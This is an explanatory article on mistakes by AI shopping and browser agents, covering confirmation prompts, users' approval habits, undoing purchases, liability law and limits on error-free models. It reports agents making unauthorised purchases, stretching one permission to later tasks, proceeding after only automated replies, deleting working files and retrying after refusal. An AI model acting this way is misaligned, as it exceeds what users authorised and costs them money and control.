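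In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the relevant cases even with its confirmation policy switched on. This is compatible with the result from ordinary tests, in which the agent reaches a payment button and recognises it as one. The workplace tests use ambiguous instructions, and an agent that wrongly believes the user has already approved the payment has no reason to ask for confirmation.

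The policy still made a large difference. It cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 24.6% to 4.6% for Terra and from 33.5% to 5.3% for Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI also tested. The cut was much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which was already more careful without the policy. OpenAI's latest system card reports Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions, which is more informative than how often it asks for confirmation because it includes cases where the agent misjudged its authority.

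Agents that work for days raise a further problem, because they can treat permission for one task as permission for the next. OpenAI tested dots for this by giving them a series of related tasks with changing limits. Moderate breaches of those limits occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

An agent may also ask for confirmation and then act without receiving it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which no person was present. Astra often asked for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. Buying a flight is a very different task, but a test of it would also miss this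 failure if it checked only whether the agent asked.

### Why asking isn't enough

A confirmation stops a wrong order only if the agent asks and the user then spots the error. Let r be the probability that the agent asks and q the probability that the user notices the mistake when asked. If a share e of all orders is wrong, the wrong orders that still go through make up e × (1 − r × q) of all orders.

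Suppose 5% of orders are wrong, the agent asks the user to confirm 92% of the time, and users spot half of the errors they are asked to confirm. Then 2.7% of all orders are wrong and still go through (0.05 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.5) = 0.027). Always asking would reduce this only to 2.5%.

| Errors the user spots (q) | Wrong orders that go through, r = 0.92 | Wrong orders that go through, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
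| 25% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0% |

Making the agent ask for confirmation more reliably achieves little as long as users miss many of the errors they are asked about. If users catch half of those errors (q = 50%), raising the share of errors the agent asks about (r) to 100% prevents two more wrong orders per thousand. Raising q to 90% instead prevents 18 more.

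Operator's system card estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, but it is close to the 92% rate at which Operator asked for confirmation. Confirmations would reduce harmful mistakes that much only if users caught nearly every error put in front of them. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%. OpenAI describes confirmations more modestly, as giving the user "a chance to intervene".

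The formula also assumes that the agent asks equally often about right and wrong orders. It may ask less often about the wrong ones, since an agent that mistakes a search for an order has probably also misjudged what the user allowed. Software can remove this problem by requiring confirmation every time. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase regardless of the model's reasoning, so r should be close to 1 for anything a dot buys through it, and the result then depends almost entirely on q.

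### Do users notice the mistakes?

The 50% is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary with the task and the kind of error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it is high. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

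A flight booking is easier to check than a program, because anyone can compare two dates. But a non-refundable fare called "Flex" can be easy to miss, like a hidden defect in a program, because the name suggests that the fare is refundable.

Fowler did catch an error in his test of Operator. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so the price seemed far too low, and he checked the page himself. The agent had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than his current one. An implausible price gives the user a reason to check, but a return flight on 16 May looks normal to someone who isn't thinking about the date.

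Supervision can help even when a website is misleading. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied dark patterns, page designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. The usual split screen, with the agent's plan on one side and its live actions on the other, divided their attention further. Someone watching an agent click through a checkout could easily miss a cheaper refundable fare further down the page.

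Users also find it hard to keep watching for the whole run. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over the agent's screen. They had to keep watching or risk missing an error. One participant disliked approving only at the end, because they then found many earlier problems in the record of the run.

### Why people approve without reading

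Browser users learned to click through warnings long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites several older studies. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people noticed or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. But Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

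Automation researchers use the term complacency for people's tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it nearly always works. Browser agents create the conditions for it. If 5% of orders are wrong, 19 out of 20 confirmation requests are for correct orders. If the error rate falls to 1%, 99 out of 100 requests are for correct orders, and the user gets even less practice at rejecting one.

Users could therefore check a better agent's orders less carefully. Suppose q falls from 50% to 20% as the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. About 0.8% of orders would then be wrong and go through, down from 2.7%, so the user is still better off. But the improvement comes entirely from the agent, because the confirmation now stops 18% of wrong orders instead of 46%.

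The best evidence of approval habits comes from programming agents, which ask far more often than shopping agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. It might, for instance, show a short command that looked routine but ran a harmful script.

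The researchers collected only reports of damage, so these numbers don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. But they suggest that too many prompts can protect a user less than a few would, because the user eventually turns them off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software professionals, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A product that uses past approvals to decide which actions to stop asking about could easily mistake these for trust.

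### Fewer prompts, at better moments

One remedy is to ask the user less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its programming agent, Claude Code, shows 84% fewer prompts when it works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can act without asking. A sandbox can't contain the effects of a purchase, because the airline charges a real card. The nearest equivalent for a browser agent is to let it search and fill the cart freely and ask only about payment, as Operator's rule already did.

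The user can also approve a plan instead of single steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, a browser agent whose users can edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser at any time and approve consequential actions. Someone buying museum tickets could edit the plan to use the museums' own websites instead of resellers. This prevents some wrong purchases, but a user approving the plan can't check a ticket price that the agent hasn't found yet.

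During long tasks, the agent may need to ask the user to confirm its work partway through. If the user checks a 50-step booking only at the end, a mistake could be anywhere in those 50 steps, and the agent may have to redo most of them. With a check after every ten steps, the user has to search only the last ten, but answers five questions instead of one. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* accepted less frequent confirmation when the agent was accurate. For a flight, it might be enough to confirm the dates and fare once, before the agent enters the passenger's details.

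A system could also ask the user to confirm only those actions that seem risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes this as the only approach that promises both few prompts and high security, but found no product using it as of May 2026. Claude's automatic mode, which runs a safety check on each action, comes fairly close. But a system won't ask about a wrong booking if it fails to recognise the booking as risky.

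### Showing what differs from the request

The content of the prompt probably matters as much as its timing. Some products show little more than "Allow this action?", which gives the user nothing to check. A prompt that shows the full booking is better, but the traveller still has to remember every condition they set and notice which one the booking doesn't meet.

Software can do that comparison instead. If it has a mandate with the user's conditions, the prompt for the Portland flight could contain three lines:

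- Return date: 16 May. You asked for 17 May.
- Total: 467 dollars. Your limit was 450 dollars.
- Refund: not confirmed. The fare is called "Flex".

The user no longer has to search for the error, only decide whether it matters. This should raise q considerably for dates and prices, though experiments with real purchases are needed to measure by how much.

As with any rule check, the values in the confirmation request have to come from the booking page, not from the agent. The software also has to check that the order it submits is the one the user approved, because the price or the cart's contents can change between approval and submission.

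*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and that they add a stronger warning or a second confirmation when the user can't. The prompt for a non-refundable ticket would then look different from the one for a restaurant reservation. Prompts should also be worded neutrally. Those in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compares several kinds of permission, describe each action without recommending approval.

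The agent also has to interpret a refusal correctly. Agents typically look for another way to complete the task when someone denies them permission, so a traveller who rejects a ticket because it's too expensive might be asked to approve another expensive ticket. If the traveller no longer wants to go at all, any further attempt to book is overreach. Letting the user give a short reason for refusing, or press a button that ends the task, would help the agent distinguish a rejected ticket from a cancelled trip.

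### Would it be easier to do it yourself?

People use an agent to save time, and every confirmation reduces the time saved. A participant in *When Should Users Check?* said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". This objection applies especially to watch mode, because the user has to sit in front of the screen while the agent works.

The objection applies less when the agent asks only a few questions about important choices. In the dark patterns study, participants were happy to hand over routine work such as looking up information, but wanted to make decisions with real consequences themselves. One participant suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user pick. Choosing a flight this way would take the user a minute or two and still save most of the searching.

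How carefully the user should check depends on what an error would cost. With 5% wrong orders and an asking rate of 92%, a careful check that raises q from 50% to 90% prevents another 1.8% of orders from going wrong. If a mistake would waste a 430-dollar ticket, the careful check is worth about eight dollars per order, easily enough to justify two minutes of reading. For a 30-dollar grocery order, it is worth about 55 cents, and many people would reasonably press "Approve" without reading closely.

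Users could avoid the small questions by approving some purchases in advance, as OpenAI plans to allow for dots. But a permission that made sense when given may not fit later circumstances. A standing approval for groceries under 50 dollars would have allowed the egg purchase, even though Fowler only wanted to know the price.

An agent booking a flight while its user is asleep can't get an immediate answer, and the fare may sell out before morning. OpenAI says that Astra in Codex, its programming agent, can ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points but waits on consequential decisions. A travel-booking agent built the same way could compare hotels overnight and wait to buy the ticket until the traveller wakes up.

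## Can a wrong purchase be undone, and who pays for it?

Suppose the traveller approves the Portland booking without noticing that the return flight leaves on 16 May. If they notice that evening and the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, they lose a few minutes. If they notice at the airport, they may lose the whole fare. The agent made the same error in both cases, so limiting the damage is separate from preventing the error.

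Let w be the share of orders that are wrong and still go through, L the loss from each such order, and v the share of that loss the user recovers. The average loss per order is w × L × (1 − v). If w is 2.7% and each wrong order wastes a $430 ticket, the average loss per order is $11.61 when users recover nothing and $1.16 when they recover 90%, even though the agent is equally accurate in both cases.

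### Which actions can be reversed?

| Action | How to reverse it | What the user may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an item to a cart | Remove it | A few seconds |
| Moving a calendar event | Move it back | An appointment, if nobody notices in time |
| Ordering goods | Cancel before the shop ships them | Usually nothing |
| Receiving goods | Return them | Postage and time |
| Buying a refundable ticket | Cancel it | The difference if fares have risen |
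| Buying a non-refundable ticket | Usually impossible after any free cancellation period | The whole fare |
| Sending a message | Usually impossible once it arrives | Privacy, or someone's goodwill |

Most of Operator's harmful mistakes in OpenAI's early test were quick to reverse, but the email to the wrong recipient was not.

Most of these remedies expire, so the user has to notice the error in time. Overreach and false reports of success make that less likely. A receipt from the shop that lists the dates and the total can help the user catch the error while the purchase can still be cancelled.

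### Snapshots, delays and spending caps

Software can make some actions easier to reverse, for example by saving snapshots, which are copies of a system that an operator can restore after a mistake. When GPT-5.6 Sol shut down the wrong virtual machines and removed working files, restoring a recent snapshot would have recovered the files.

A staged commit keeps changes in a draft until someone releases them. An agent could write ten emails and save them as drafts, so the user can delete the wrong one before any are sent. Some email services similarly wait a few seconds before sending a message, so the user can cancel it.

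Delayed payment applies the same idea to money. The agent places the order, but the payment service waits an hour before releasing the funds. This helps only if the seller agrees to wait too. An airline is unlikely to hold a seat at today's price for someone who hasn't paid, unless it already offers that option.

A spending cap limits the total loss from wrong purchases, though it doesn't reverse them. If the agent's card has a monthly limit of 500 dollars, the agent can't lose more than that on the card in a month. The cap would stop an agent from buying a hundred expensive mugs instead of one, but it wouldn't prevent small wrong orders such as Operator's eggs.

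Snapshots work only on systems the agent's developer or user controls. Yin and colleagues could reset their copy of Amazon after every run because they hosted it, but nobody outside Amazon can reset the real shop. Restoring the browser to its state before the purchase could even make things worse. The agent would lose its record of the ticket while the airline kept the booking, so the agent might buy a second ticket.

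Undoing a purchase on someone else's website means taking another action, such as cancelling the order or returning the item, which works only if the seller's rules allow it. An agent can get this action wrong too, for instance by cancelling the outbound flight instead of the return flight.

### Is the order binding?

If the airline refuses a refund, the traveller probably won't succeed in the United States by arguing that the agent made the contract. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The official comment treats a user's software as a tool, so an order the software sends is normally the user's own.

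Section 10 contains an exception for errors. It lets an individual escape an order that resulted from their own error in dealing with another party's "electronic agent", such as a shop's checkout software. The exception applies only if that software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, the individual must also meet three conditions:

- They promptly tell the other party about the error and that they didn't intend the order.
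- They take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other party asks them to.
- They haven't used it or benefited from it.

The official comment distinguishes a buyer who types 1,000 widgets when they want 100 from a buyer who orders 100 and whose own system changes the number to 1,000. A browser agent that is asked for one mug and orders a hundred is more like the second buyer's system. Section 10 lets the buyer undo an order changed this way only if buyer and seller had agreed on a security procedure that would have detected the change, and the seller didn't follow it. Few people have such an agreement with a shop.

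Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the exception more generously. They argue that customers can reverse a purchase if the company behind their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and that no contract can remove this right. They advise these companies to let customers review each order before it becomes final.

The wording of section 10 makes this reading doubtful. The exception covers errors by an individual, and the official comment leaves errors by the software to other rules. This reading would also make the airline refund a ticket because of a flaw in software it had nothing to do with. Stern and Greenwood themselves call the practical effects of these provisions "largely untested".

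Even on their reading, a user who confirms an order can lose the right to reverse it. A traveller who had the chance to review the booking but overlooked the wrong date has arguably accepted it. The seller may then be able to keep the money because the user approved the order on a screen meant to prevent such errors.

The general law of mistake remains. As Stern and Greenwood explain, a party can sometimes escape a contract over a mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake harmed them materially and they didn't bear the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. They imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note mentioning the conference in Texas.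 The airline gets no such clue from a return flight on 16 May.

### Target's terms for shopping agents

Merchants can also settle some of these questions in their terms. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (version of 22 March 2026) permit only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. An approved agent may use the customer's account to place orders and start returns, within any limits the customer has set.

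Under Target's terms, actions within the permissions that the customer approved count as authorised by the customer. Under a later, broader passage, any purchase by an authorised agent counts as authorised. If an agent with permission only to buy groceries ordered a television, the purchase would be authorised under the second passage but not the first. The broader passage may not decide the outcome of a dispute, because Target also considers the permissions in force at the time, the evidence of authorisation, account protections and the applicable law.

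Customers must review what their agent does and promptly report anything they believe was unauthorised. The company doesn't guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances" and says it isn't responsible for what third-party agents do.

For most goods, the return policy matters more than these clauses. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* reports that, according to a Target spokesperson, purchases made by agents remain eligible for returns or exchanges, so a customer with the wrong shirt can send it back without proving whose mistake it was.

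### Can the user dispute the card payment?

A cardholder can ask their bank to reverse a payment, a process called a chargeback. One common ground is that the cardholder didn't authorise the payment. This works well for a stolen card, but an agent's error is harder to classify because the user gave the agent the card and wanted it to buy something.

Visa released a framework for payments by agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the rules require identity verification and a special token that stands in for the card number. Mastercard had products for agents at the time, but its public processing rules didn't mention them.

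According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, Visa's rules of 24 October make the cardholder responsible for the actions of the agent's provider and add no new dispute procedure. Chargeflow sells help with chargebacks, so it has an interest in making merchants worry about them. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a vendor's newsletter, describes Visa's position in much the same way.

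The newsletter repeats an example from the law firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller, but the passenger has only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The ticket is useless, yet every record shows a valid purchase. Visa requires merchants to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but as TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* points out, a confirmation doesn't record how the agent understood the request or why it chose that flight.

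American Express has gone further than Visa by promising to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. For a cardholder whose agent is registered, this may be the closest thing to insurance against the agent's mistakes. But the promise comes from one network, and a general browser agent that types a card number into a checkout page may not qualify.

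The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, has warned that disputes over wrong and duplicate orders could overwhelm the existing system for handling them, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*.

### The right to change one's mind in the EU and UK

In the EU, a consumer who buys goods online generally has 14 days from delivery to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, though the buyer may have to pay to send the goods back. The UK has essentially the same rule. If an agent orders the wrong printer, its user can usually return it without having to prove that the order was a mistake.

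The right of withdrawal doesn't cover many things people want agents to buy. It excludes passenger transport, including flights. It also excludes hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for specific dates, food that spoils quickly, and goods made to the customer's specifications. Businesses don't have the right either, so a company whose agent bought the wrong office supplies would depend on the seller's return policy.

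On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. Article 26 would require consumers to choose one of three settings when they first use such software (William Fry, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). The software could ask before every contract, ask only before contracts that meet criteria the consumer has set, such as a price, or never ask. Under any setting, it would have to ask if its provider is paid for proposing the contract or has another conflict of interest.

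Under the proposal, consumers would keep their rights even if they let the agent act alone. But it leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction would depend on which of the 27 member states' laws applies. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that Parliament and Council haven't yet taken positions. The rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

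### What a signed mandate proves

These disputes are easier to settle with a reliable record of what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates such a record using digital signatures, which show who approved it and reveal any later changes. An Intent Mandate records the limits the user set, and a Cart Mandate records the purchase. The merchant also signs the checkout it offers, so it can't later claim to have offered a different price.

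| Question in a dispute | What AP2's records can show |
|---|---|
| Did the user approve these limits? | Yes |
| Did the merchant offer this cart at this price? | Yes |
| Did anyone change the records later? | Yes |
| Did the limits express what the user meant? | No |
| Did the cart match the request? | Only where both records state the point precisely |
| Who should bear the loss? | No |

For the Portland flight, an investigator could compare the 450-dollar limit with the price in the cart. But if the user asked for a refundable ticket and the cart contains a "Flex" fare, the signatures prove only that both records are genuine. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues write that such protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it. If the mandate misstates the request and the user signed it without noticing, the record even supports the wrong booking.

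The evidence may also lack the terms shown on the merchant's pages. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a resort room whose final price exceeds the budget. Only the agent recorded the terms displayed when it made the decision, and the resort may well dispute that record. AP2 helps only with merchants that have adopted it.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after the user told it to find one for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the agent still had a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for another purpose.

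Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records and is tied to a signed set of limits. The retailer would check those limits at checkout and reject the shirt order. This would prevent the error as well as document it, but all the companies would have to take part. AP2 meets some of these requirements, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how a user can retrieve it.

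### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill covers "custodial user agents", which users authorise to act for them in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Luitel reports that the bill would generally require these agents to keep real-time records of their actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority, and for keeping records that others can audit.

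The bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. In the shirt case, the agent would have a better log, but the user might still struggle to connect that log to the charge.

The bill had not become law by mid-November. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Chargeflow found no law in force in the US, EU or UK written specifically for agents' purchases.

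### Who should bear the cost?

At a conference in June, Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects financial data, called liability "wide open right now" and said companies were negotiating it one by one (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). The outcome matters beyond any single dispute, because whoever pays for errors has a reason to prevent them.

Users bear most of the cost under Visa's rules, and under Target's terms when a return isn't possible. This encourages them to set low spending limits and read the confirmation, and they know best what they wanted. But they can't improve the model. If the developer reduces wrong bookings of $430 tickets from 2.7% to 0.9%, users save an average of about $7.74 per booking, while the developer pays for the work. The improvement may attract customers, but only if they can tell that the agent is more accurate,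 and companies rarely publish error rates for ordinary purchases.

Making merchants pay would encourage them to state their fees clearly and offer longer cancellation periods. But a shop that delivers exactly what the agent ordered usually doesn't see the user's instruction, so it can't know that the order is wrong. If it had to refund every such order, it might raise its prices or block agents, as some large sellers already do. Merchants may end up paying for some errors anyway. Matt Maher of M7 Innovations told the same conference that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund, whatever the terms said.

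Agent developers are best placed to reduce the errors, since they control the harness, the checks and the confirmation screen. They can also spread the cost of errors across all orders. If 1% of $50 orders were wrong and nobody could recover the money, a charge of 50 cents per order would cover the losses. At the same error rate, the charge on a $430 ticket would be $4.30, which some travellers might find too much to pay to save a few minutes of searching.

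Full compensation would give users less reason to check an order, and someone who simply regretted a purchase could blame the agent. A cautious developer might respond by requiring more confirmations or refusing to handle expensive purchases. The company that sells the agent may not have built the model. Stern and Greenwood found that many model developers' contracts put much of the liability on the companies building agents with their models. A small company could then have to pay for reasoning errors that it can't fix by training the model.

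One reasonable rule would be that the developer pays when an order breaks the recorded mandate, and the user pays when it doesn't. The developer would pay for the flight on 16 May, unless the traveller had knowingly accepted the new date. The user would pay for the flight with the impossible connection, because the mandate didn't include a minimum connection time.

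## Could an error-free agent be built, or shown to be error-free?

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that no language model can be free of errors. Even if they are wrong and someone builds an agent that never makes a mistake, its developer would still need statistical evidence to convince users or an insurer of this.

### An error on some input

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that turns any string of text into another string. The paper assumes that a function f gives the one correct output for every input, and defines a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on at least one input. An agent's command to click on a date is also an output, so the definition covers wrong actions as well as false statements.

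The proof uses Cantor's diagonalisation method. Suppose a program could list every model in some class as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible inputs are listed as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The correct answers can then be defined so that the answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s output, the answer to s₂ differs from h₂'s output, and so on. This makes every model on the list wrong about at least one input. If the correct answer to each input also differs from the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the training data or the model's design, so it still holds if they are improved.

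But f is constructed to contradict the models, unlike a shopper's request. A few lines of code can always tell correctly whether a flight leaves on 17 May, or whether $467 is more than $450, and the proof doesn't rule out a language model that does the same. It shows that every model gets some task wrong, but a model could still get every flight booking right. Bookings also involve texts of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and in principle an enormous table could hold an acceptable action for each.

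Xu and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to a model that gets information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a calculator. A model with a calculator is still a program, so the same proof applies to the combination, but it again requires a function constructed to contradict that particular system.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but deny that it explains any practical problem. They argue that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone draws a positive whole number and gets 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of drawing one is 1/2^20, or less than one in a million.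 Similarly, a model could fail on infinitely many requests that hardly any user would make.

There is a proof that a developer with enough correct training examples can make the probability of an error as close to zero as desired, provided the examples come from the same distribution as the requests in actual use. The proof uses a program that memorises its examples and repeats the stored answer when it gets the same input. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible ten-character inputs.

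Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend using this program. They conclude that a model's errors in practice come from its data or its algorithm, not from a law of logic. The result removes an objection to error-free agents but doesn't show how to build one. It also assumes that the future resembles the training data, which isn't true when, for example, an airline changes the fares on a booking page the model has memorised.

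### Tasks that need too many steps

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than the model performs, and that a second model can't reliably check the result. To process N tokens (words or parts of words), a standard model needs roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The total doesn't depend on how hard the question is. A small Llama model performed the same number of operations, about 109 billion, on every 17-token input, whether the input was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

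One of their examples is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route would take about 60 quadrillion comparisons, but a standard method takes about n² × 2^n steps for n cities, which is about 420 million for 20 cities.

According to their theorem, a model will unavoidably hallucinate on tasks where the number of steps grows at least as fast as n³, where n is smaller than the prompt length N. But by their formula, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is greater than d, which is in the thousands for most current models. Checking 50 flights against six conditions takes only 300 comparisons.

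A model also does further computation with each token it writes, and reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this is enough, because each step has the same limit and the budget for reasoning is too small for many hard tasks. They present this as an intuition and leave the analysis to later work. In support, they cite a study in which reasoning models failed on larger Towers of Hanoi puzzles, but MAKER has since solved a version with more than a million moves.

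The argument does affect some shopping requests. A user might want the cheapest order to visit 20 cities, or a basket that uses up a gift card to the last cent. The gift card request is a version of the subset sum problem, which Xu and colleagues list among the tasks on which models are prone to hallucinate. With 20 products there are about a million possible baskets, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly, but with 60 there are more than a billion billion. The agent can run such a program for small cases and, for large ones, offer a good basket without claiming it is the best.

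Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than a single model, and that other software can support or constrain a model. One of their examples comes from Vianai, Vishal Sikka's company. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the computation, but this would not matter to a traveller who gets the right ticket.

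### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calculate how often a model must err. Their result concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. They compare writing a correct statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. Any language model can take it by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. In the simplest version of the result, the model's own error rate when writing is then at least

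2 × m − V/E − δ

where m is the share of test statements it misclassifies, V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, in this case how far the share of high-probability statements in the model's own output differs from their share in the training text.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For such facts, m approaches one half and the lower bound on errors approaches 100%. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

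The refund rules of a small airline are a similar kind of fact. A model recalling them from memory may well invent something plausible, but a browser agent can open the page and read them. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search for information. But their lower bound on errors is high only where the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a clearly written refund rule usually lets it do so.

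The formula also allows for a model that never errs, but such a model must have a large δ, which means it no longer imitates its training text faithfully. Training after the base stage can have this effect. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are unavoidable in general is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

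Some related results use a definition of error that doesn't suit shopping. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the collection of documents behind the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. By that definition, an agent that correctly reported today's fare would be hallucinating.

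### The cost of declining

A shopping agent can say "I don't know" by returning the task to the user without buying anything, and an agent that always did this would never make a wrong purchase. A more useful program might reorder one brand of coffee from one shop, but only if the product number, price and address matched the previous order. This program could be nearly error-free, but it couldn't do other tasks, such as booking a flight.

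Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess too often because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The same calculation works for purchases. If a correct booking saves the user ten dollars' worth of effort and a wrong one wastes 430 dollars, an error loses 43 times as much as a success gains. The agent should buy only if it is more than 43/44, or about 98%, confident.

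OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a model that declined to answer more often made far fewer errors on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, about two thirds less often, while its share of correct answers was only slightly lower (22% compared with 24%). But GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, and declining can't prevent errors that a model doesn't suspect.

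*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a perspective paper on applying established engineering methods to AI, counts it as reliable behaviour when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the decision to a person. This is sensible, but a developer could report a perfect record by having the agent decline every difficult order, so an error rate for purchases means little without the share of requests the agent completed.

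### How many faultless orders are enough?

Suppose an agent makes an error on each order with probability p, and the orders are independent. The probability of n orders without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a faultless test leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n runs without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

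| Claimed error rate | Faultless runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | About 7 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 8 years |

No number of runs shows that the error rate is zero, because 3/n never reaches zero.

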